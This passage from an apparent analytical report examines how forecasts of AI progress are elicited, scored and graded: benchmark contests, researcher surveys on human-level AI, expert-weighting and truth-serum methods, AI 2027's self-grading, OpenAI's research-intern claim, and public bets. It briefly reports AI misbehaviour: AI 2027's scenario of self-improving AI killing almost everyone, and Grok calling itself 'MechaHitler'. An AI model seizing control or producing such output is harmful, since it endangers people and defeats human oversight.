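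A weak forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating and a strong one by holding back. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report roughly what they believe, provided both think they have a chance of winning and both are uncertain enough about the events and each other's forecasts. These conditions are more likely to hold in a contest with a moderate number of questions, because in a long contest the better forecaster builds a clear lead.

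Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. In practice, they note, organizers do better by collecting honest forecasts and combining them with a more sophisticated method. An investor or regulator who reads only one contestant's probabilities has no other forecasts to combine them with.

These distortions probably don't explain Hypermind's errors on MATH and MMLU, assuming it paid those forecasters by their scores, as it typically does. The distortions matter more when forecasters compete for a leaderboard place or superforecaster status, as they did in the intelligence tournaments.

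### What settles the question

Scores and prizes also depend on someone deciding what happened, which is harder for benchmarks than it looks. In August 2023 a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. The record for June, set without such help, had been 69.6%. The organizers had ruled out calculators early in 2022, because a program can find many of the answers by trying every possibility. But they had announced this in a comment under one Metaculus question, and a reader of Steinhardt's post could find nothing in the text of another question that excluded the higher score. The paper behind the 69.6% also described a method that gained about 10 points more, but it didn't count because the researchers had trained it on data that the contest did not allow.

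Results can also change after scoring. In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI first recorded a top score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error.

Some benchmarks contain wrong answers or faulty tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected edition of FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems. The survey's forecast of 40% for 2025 had almost exactly matched the actual score, but that score came from the faulty edition. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark also in the survey, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems were ones that models often failed, and they made up 28% of the benchmark. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty,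 so a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Flaws like these can make a forecast of a benchmark score wrong even when the forecaster has judged the models' abilities correctly.

METR can measure a model's time horizon reliably only if it has tasks long enough for the model to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 the best model's 50% horizon was at least that long. If one person forecast 20 hours for the end of the year and another forecast 60, they may never learn who was closer. LEAP's question about the 80% horizon can be scored more reliably, since 3 hours is well below the limit. But in March METR corrected its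 method, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. Another change of that size would be about twice the gap between the panel's median forecast and the figure reached in May.

When no measurement can settle a question, organizers sometimes settle it by asking people. LEAP asks panelists what percentage of the panel will say in December 2030 that AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities, and a critic objected to this in a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it slow, should answer 30% for "slow" despite believing it has no chance of being true. The critic said the institute had already agreed to correct a related error in how it described the results.

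In a similar question, the persuasion tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. To score well, they have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress.

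## Expert surveys on the arrival of human-level AI

Organizers can score a forecast of what Bostrom will think in 2030 when that year comes, but if an AI researcher gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, nobody can grade the answer for about twenty years. Surveys have still collected thousands of these forecasts, and researchers have invented ways to weight or reward them before they can be graded.

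### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey and defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In later surveys, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to consider what is feasible, not what businesses will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A separate question covers when machines will be able to do every occupation, which the surveys call full automation of labour.

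*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The table takes that survey's results from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
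|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In the fourth survey, 1,580 replies remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

Nine in ten people invited to the latest survey did not respond, so the sample could be unrepresentative. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers kept the invitation vague, sent reminders and paid respondents about $50 regardless of their answers. In 2023 they also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. People whose first degree was from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Employees of the leading AI developers are probably under-represented too, since Portfolio notes that these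 companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

A bigger concern is that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. For most of the others, the date was probably closer to a first impression than a forecast. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

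### One question, two dates

The surveys use two question formats to measure when respondents expect HLMI. Half the respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure the same beliefs, so random halves of a large sample should produce roughly the same curve.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years put the 50% point for human-level AI in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The wording of the question therefore made a 17-year difference, more than the 14 years by which developments in AI moved the combined date between 2016 and 2023. The trend toward earlier dates is still real, because the surveys have used both versions throughout, and Grace and colleagues also found a significant shift between 2022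 and 2023 among respondents who named years.

The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations was larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the fourth survey. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ. One possible reason is that before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about surgeons, truck drivers and whichever job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

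A sponsor can't yet penalize forecasters for being wrong about 2047, but it can ask each of them two questions: in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50%, and how likely it is by a given year. Someone who answers 2040 to the first question and then gives a 25% chance by 2040 has contradicted themselves, and the sponsor can ask them to resolve the contradiction immediately. This wouldn't show which answer was better, but it would prevent forecasters from publishing whichever answer suited them.

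The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts fits a type of curve that eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that HLMI may never arrive. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the rest were sure that it wouldn't arrive before 2100, the average probability would be 50% for the 65 years in between, and any of those years could serve as the median.

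### How much the definition explains

Other surveys set different thresholds. The LEAP surveys defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

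Someone who held both of the experts' median beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50% only for a date some years later, so the experts' 2050 does not mean an even chance of AGI by that year.

Metaculus asks when two kinds of AI will arrive. "Weakly general" AI must pass a few tests of conversation, reasoning, mathematics and video-game play. "General" AI must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 the community's median dates were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. Since the same website asked both questions at the same time, the four-year gap probably reflects the different definitions.

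Changes in the date for a single question, by contrast, reflect changes of opinion. Grace and colleagues report that the median for the stronger system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. By July 2026, it was slightly later than in early 2025.

When a survey defines AGI loosely, respondents may disagree about whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by eight points.

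Different definitions don't fully explain the difference in forecasts. HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not, so HLMI should usually take longer, even though LEAP sets a higher standard of performance. But the forecasts are 2042 for HLMI and 2050 or later for AGI. The two groups of respondents must therefore disagree about the pace of progress, or the wording must have affected their answers in some other way.

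An earlier survey found a similar mismatch. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in 2019 when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, which is easier than doing all tasks. The answer was 2060, about the same as in 2016. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier median, between 2040 and 2050, from experts asked in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

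### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. In early 2023 a reader scored the median answers of respondents who had named years. By his count, the researchers had expected nine milestones to be reached by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Multiplying the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

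The researchers judged the overall pace well, but there is much less evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. If all 32 milestones were included, someone who knew only that ten would be reached could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The number reached is also a matter of judgement, since people can disagree about whether a robot folds laundry well enough. The scoring left out the respondents who had given probabilities, because the shortest period those probabilities covered was ten years, which ended only in 2026.

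The forecasts for HLMI itself will be hard to test even when their early dates pass. The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, someone who forecast 10% will have given that outcome a probability of 90%, and someone who forecast 1% will have given it 99%. The result would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

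Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed a method for choosing which experts to believe when the main question has no answer yet. In his classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), organizers ask experts the main question along with test questions whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question.

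These three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should on average have one correct answer fall below the 5th percentile, nine between that and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert's results would differ from this pattern by chance at least as much as the tested expert's did.

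Suppose the four bins hold 1, 8, 9 and 2 of Anna's answers. The standard formula gives her a calibration score of 0.83. Ben is overconfident. His bins hold 4, 6, 6 and 4 answers, so eight of the 20 lie outside his 90% ranges, and he scores 0.006.

Cooke also scores informativeness, which is how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over all the plausible values. Suppose Anna scores 1 and Ben, whose ranges are narrower, scores 2. Multiplying the scores gives weights of

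Anna: 0.83 × 1 = 0.83

Ben: 0.006 × 2 = 0.012

Anna therefore gets almost 99% of the weight. If she gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2040 and Ben gives a 70% chance, a simple average is 45%, while Cooke's method gives 21%. The method usually also drops anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold, which would remove Ben. He can't make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges, because experts' informativeness scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few, while their calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands.

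Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 studies that included test questions with known answers. They set the weights from most of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The gain came from informativeness, which roughly doubled, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. The method therefore suits someone who needs a decisive answer better than someone whose main worry is overconfidence.

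AI forecasting has plenty of possible test questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the same panel, and some of its questions about benchmarks have already resolved. The number of questions can greatly affect whether a forecaster passes a calibration test. If Ben had answered only ten questions with the same proportion of errors, his calibration score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006, and he would have passed at a 5% threshold.

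Twenty benchmark questions may provide far fewer than 20 independent tests. Cooke's formula treats errors as independent, but the forecast errors on MATH and MMLU were not. An expert who expects fast progress in everything will look well or badly calibrated depending on whether progress was fast during the test period.

Weighting experts' opinions also can't correct an error they all share, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest opinions. If every expert gives HLMI between a 20% and a 40% chance by 2040 because they all overlook the same thing, Cooke's method can't produce 80%. The same limit applies to averages of AI developers' own forecasts, which the EU's code of practice lets them take into account.

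### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to reward people for honest answers that nobody could verify. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the percentage of other people who would give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

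score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose researchers must say whether HLMI will arrive by 2050. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who say yes score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and those who say no score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. A further score rewards respondents for predicting the shares accurately, so they can't gain by deliberately predicting badly.

The method depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who expects HLMI by 2050 has presumably seen persuasive evidence and will think that others have seen it too. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, which makes "yes" her best answer. Prelec proved that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

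Some evidence suggests that this scoring method makes people more candid. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told a randomly chosen group that a donation to charity would depend on the honesty of their answers, as judged by the method. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Few respondents can have checked the mathematics, so hearing that honesty would be rewarded may have been enough.

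AI Impacts' respondents have little to gain from giving a false date, so dishonesty is probably not the main problem with surveys on AI timelines. The method might be more useful for surveying a developer's employees if they were skewing their answers to protect the share price, but the payment would have to outweigh their interest in the value of their shares.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same idea to find correct answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), they asked people whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes. Those who knew the capital was Harrisburg said no but predicted that most others would say yes, so "no" was more common than the group had predicted. Across 490 questions, choosing the answer that was more common than predicted led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

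The method works because some people know the capital and also know that others are likely to get it wrong. In the HLMI example, it would choose "yes", although 60% of researchers said "no". The minority might have better evidence, or researchers might misjudge what their colleagues think. If everyone shares the same mistaken belief and expects the others to share it, no answer is more popular than expected, so the method can't detect the mistake.

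### Rewarding agreement with another skilled group

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when the true answer is unavailable. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organizers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If that median is 30%, someone who said 40% receives a penalty of (0.40 − 0.30)², or 0.01. The organizers can calculate the penalties and pay everyone within days.

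A forecaster who knows only that the other group is skilled and working hard has no better guide to its median than the evidence itself, so trying to match that median is much the same as trying to be right. When Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve, forecasters rewarded for matching were about as accurate as those graded on the outcomes. This is encouraging evidence that the reward motivates effort, but the test used questions on which skilled people could be expected to get close to the truth. When forecasting a date decades away, two skilled groups can agree without either being close.

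When participants are rewarded for matching a group's forecast, the choice of group can determine their answer. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Whatever they believe themselves, participants should say about 0.4% if they are rewarded for matching the superforecasters and about 3% if they are rewarded for matching the experts.

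Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from correcting a shared error. Suppose a forecaster has strong evidence that HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects the other group to say 30%. The forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 80% and none for reporting 30%. An employee who had seen an unreleased model would have the same reason to leave that evidence out of their forecast. Organizers could let the groups exchange evidence before forecasting, but then their agreement would be less informative, since they might be repeating each other's mistakes.

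### From months to decades

Cooke's weights and reciprocal scoring both rely on the assumption that people who do well on questions whose answers can be checked will also do well at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The tournaments that identified superforecasters provide only weak evidence for this, because their questions stayed open for about 100 days on average.

Evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts is rare, but *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, even over short periods. Accuracy also declined faster with time for border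 changes.

This suggests that short-range questions can help identify subjects on which long-range forecasts are worth having. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. A forecaster could do reasonably well by expecting most countries to stay as they were, but expecting no change is a poor starting point for forecasting AI.

The AI Impacts surveys give another reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their dates for 32 narrow tasks earlier by an average of one year, but moved HLMI earlier by 13 years. Distant dates can be expected to move more, but the HLMI date also moved much more in proportion, since researchers expected most of the tasks within about a decade and HLMI in 37 years. The HLMI date evidently depends on beliefs that a few years of news can overturn and that the task forecasts hardly test.

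One such belief is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The surveys asked about the argument that AI that does nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone who believes it should expect a much shorter wait between AI that can do most research and AI that can do everything than someone who doesn't. Two forecasters could disagree completely about the argument and still have given the same forecasts for every benchmark question that has resolved so far.

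## AI 2027, self-grading and public bets

The best-known forecast of AI speeding up its own development is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. The forecasters have staked their reputations by making predictions that readers can check and then grading their own accuracy, although no sponsor pays them to be accurate and no regulator penalizes them for bias.

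Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. He already had a reputation to lose because of a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI victories over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge.

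In the scenario, AI systems take over programming at a fictional company, OpenBrain, early in 2027. They then improve themselves so quickly that within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 calls this period the takeoff. In one ending, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of them.

The year in the title was roughly Kokotajlo's median when work began in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but his co-author Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters in Steinhardt's benchmark contest, told Filan (2026) in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, which is consistent with a later median because a long tail of late dates puts a forecast's median after its most likely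 year. Few readers would guess from the title that Kokotajlo's median was later than 2027.

### The uncertainty in the model

The authors supported the date with a computer model that drew many of its inputs at random, much as NASA's project teams do. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model extrapolates time horizons, and in the version that titotal criticized most, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

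4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a "superhuman coder" was still mid-2026.

The forecast depends heavily on the 10%. At 5% the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 15% it would take 30. The model included no uncertainty about the 10% or the 15-minute starting value, so its range of dates was too narrow. Cottier and colleagues' forecast of a billion-dollar training run had the same fault, because it included no uncertainty about GPT-4's cost.

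titotal also found that a graph the team had circulated as its prediction hadn't come from the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed, and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. Lifland's next version of the model let the 10% vary. But they rejected the broader complaint that the model had too little evidence behind it. Data on several important factors didn't exist, they argued, and a forecaster who leaves those factors out is also making a guess. They considered their model the least bad one available.

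Both sides have a point. titotal fitted two curves almost equally well to the same time-horizon data, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. The date therefore depended on judgement, and the write-up should have made that clearer. But Lifland published a forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder, later than his model's median of December 2028, to allow for errors he hadn't found.

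### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and expresses each result as a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means progress was as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
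| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff runs from roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then moved it back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly.

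The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, which gives 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power said less about AI's abilities. Choosing the less flattering method counts in favour of their honesty, but a less scrupulous grader could have chosen the other one.

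The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed, so anyone who had relied on the graph would consider the forecast wrong.

Other grades compare one estimate with another. The scenario included figures for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which nobody observes directly. After publication, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI doubled their coding speed. The authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and then judged that by late 2025 it had only just reached their original figure for early 2025. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of them attributed the poor grade mostly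 to this revision. The authors also guessed that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, but said they were extremely unsure.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the story's descriptions verbal grades, such as "broadly accurate" for the claim that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. The authors conceded that some descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. One prediction was that AI models would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly but not entirely because of what users had asked, and the authors left open whether this counted against the prediction. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something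 goes wrong.

In August 2026 the authors graded themselves again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up, because the authors had dropped the late-2025 computing predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and had changed how they graded uplift. They also reported that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, although the scenario had predicted this would happen by then, and that the public paid less attention to AI than they had predicted, at least according to the survey they had chosen as a measure.

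Self-graders have the most freedom when a forecast is partly right. The State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review, graded its ten forecasts from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The report gives a reason for every grade and tells readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

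### The moving medians

Kokotajlo and Lifland also publish their revised dates, but they have changed the milestone they forecast. They used to forecast a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's programming far faster and more cheaply than a person. Since around the start of 2026, they have forecast an automated coder, a somewhat lower bar that is met when the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

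| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | automated coder in mid-2028 | automated coder about as much earlier as Kokotajlo's |

Lifland's first revision was larger than it looks, because he moved his date two years later and also switched to an easier milestone. Several newspapers exaggerated Kokotajlo's revision. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, four of them presented a prediction from the team's new model as Kokotajlo's view, although the model was running on Lifland's inputs. They then compared it with the scenario's date of 2027, which was a most likely year rather than a median. In the post, the team accepts some of the blame because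 it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the delay, partly because of METR's revised time-horizon measurements. Shortly before the update, Lifland told Filan that the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue from its coding tool might shorten his timelines.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, and the authors added a method based on uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

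5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the answer would be spring 2030. If it were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, it would be autumn 2027.

This method, the time-horizon method and a revenue-based method gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

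The August update also states that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which was previously unclear. This assumption makes the forecasts harder to score, because OpenAI has already paused some of its training on safety grounds. If mid-2028 passes without an automated coder, judging whether Kokotajlo was wrong will require estimating how much of the delay came from such pauses.

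### OpenAI meets its own target

Companies also grade themselves. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

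The definition's phrase "can carry out" sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one such task in ten would arguably qualify. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged the successes, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, which are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition, needed at least one human intervention.

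OpenAI also reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek notes that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and doesn't expect the overall pace of research to increase as quickly as they do.

An outsider can check that the announcement came before the deadline and try similar tasks on OpenAI's released models, but the company's own tasks, transcripts and human corrections are internal. An independent evaluator with access to them could check the claim more thoroughly, preferably with the tasks and required success rate fixed beforehand. Such an evaluation would be even more useful for the 2028 goal, which OpenAI describes only as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

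A target also differs from a forecast, because a company may set a target that it expects to miss. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear what probability Anthropic attaches to its own prediction. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but some of the company's other statements don't. Redwood Research also warns that if a developer keeps its most powerful systems in-house, outsiders may learn late whether the prediction came true.

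### What a bet reveals

Betting forces people to be more exact. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

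Someone who risks A to win B breaks even when the probability of winning is A ÷ (A + B). Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding, and for Marcus at any lower probability. The odds therefore show that Brundage was very confident, but they show little about Marcus, who could accept the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed. Marcus's later forecasts are more informative. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

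An offer to bet is weaker evidence of a forecaster's confidence than a bet someone has accepted. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction false. His statement gave no odds, and he would have lost money only if someone had accepted the bet.

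Longer bets are harder to interpret because the winner must wait, and may not be able to enjoy the money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if AGI exists by then. A trader thinks this has a 60% chance, but expects that in a third of those cases people will be dead or money will be useless. That leaves a 40% chance of a dollar worth having. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the most she should pay today is

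0.40 ÷ 1.04⁹ ≈ $0.28.

Someone who read the price as a probability would think she gave AGI a 28% chance, less than half of what she believes.

Paying the pessimist in advance avoids part of this problem, because he can spend the money before the disaster he predicts. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't destroyed humanity by the start of 2030.

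The delay still makes it harder to infer beliefs from the odds. If Caplan's $100 would otherwise have earned nothing after inflation for 13 years, he breaks even at a 50% chance of catastrophe. The break-even chance falls to 35% if the money would have earned 2% a year after inflation, and to 6% if it would have earned 5%. The small stake is also a weak incentive, and Caplan needs to trust Yudkowsky to pay.

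In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his economics midterm, Caplan bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would reliably earn As on such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 earned an A that March. A single bet can't show whether Caplan's probabilities are calibrated, but this one kept him from redefining the question after seeing the grade.

Prediction markets let anyone with money make such bets. A contract that pays $1 if a company releases a model by the end of the month might trade at 30 cents, and over so short a period the price is close to a probability. The best-informed traders are the company's employees. One of Steinhardt's contestants skipped a question because he already knew GPT-4's result, but a less scrupulous employee could buy the contract at 30 cents knowing that the launch was set for Tuesday. That trade would make the price more accurate, at the expense of whoever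 sold the contract. An employee with a say in the launch date could also profit by changing it, and then the price would reflect the employee's bet as much as the company's progress.

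## European duties to estimate training compute and capability timelines

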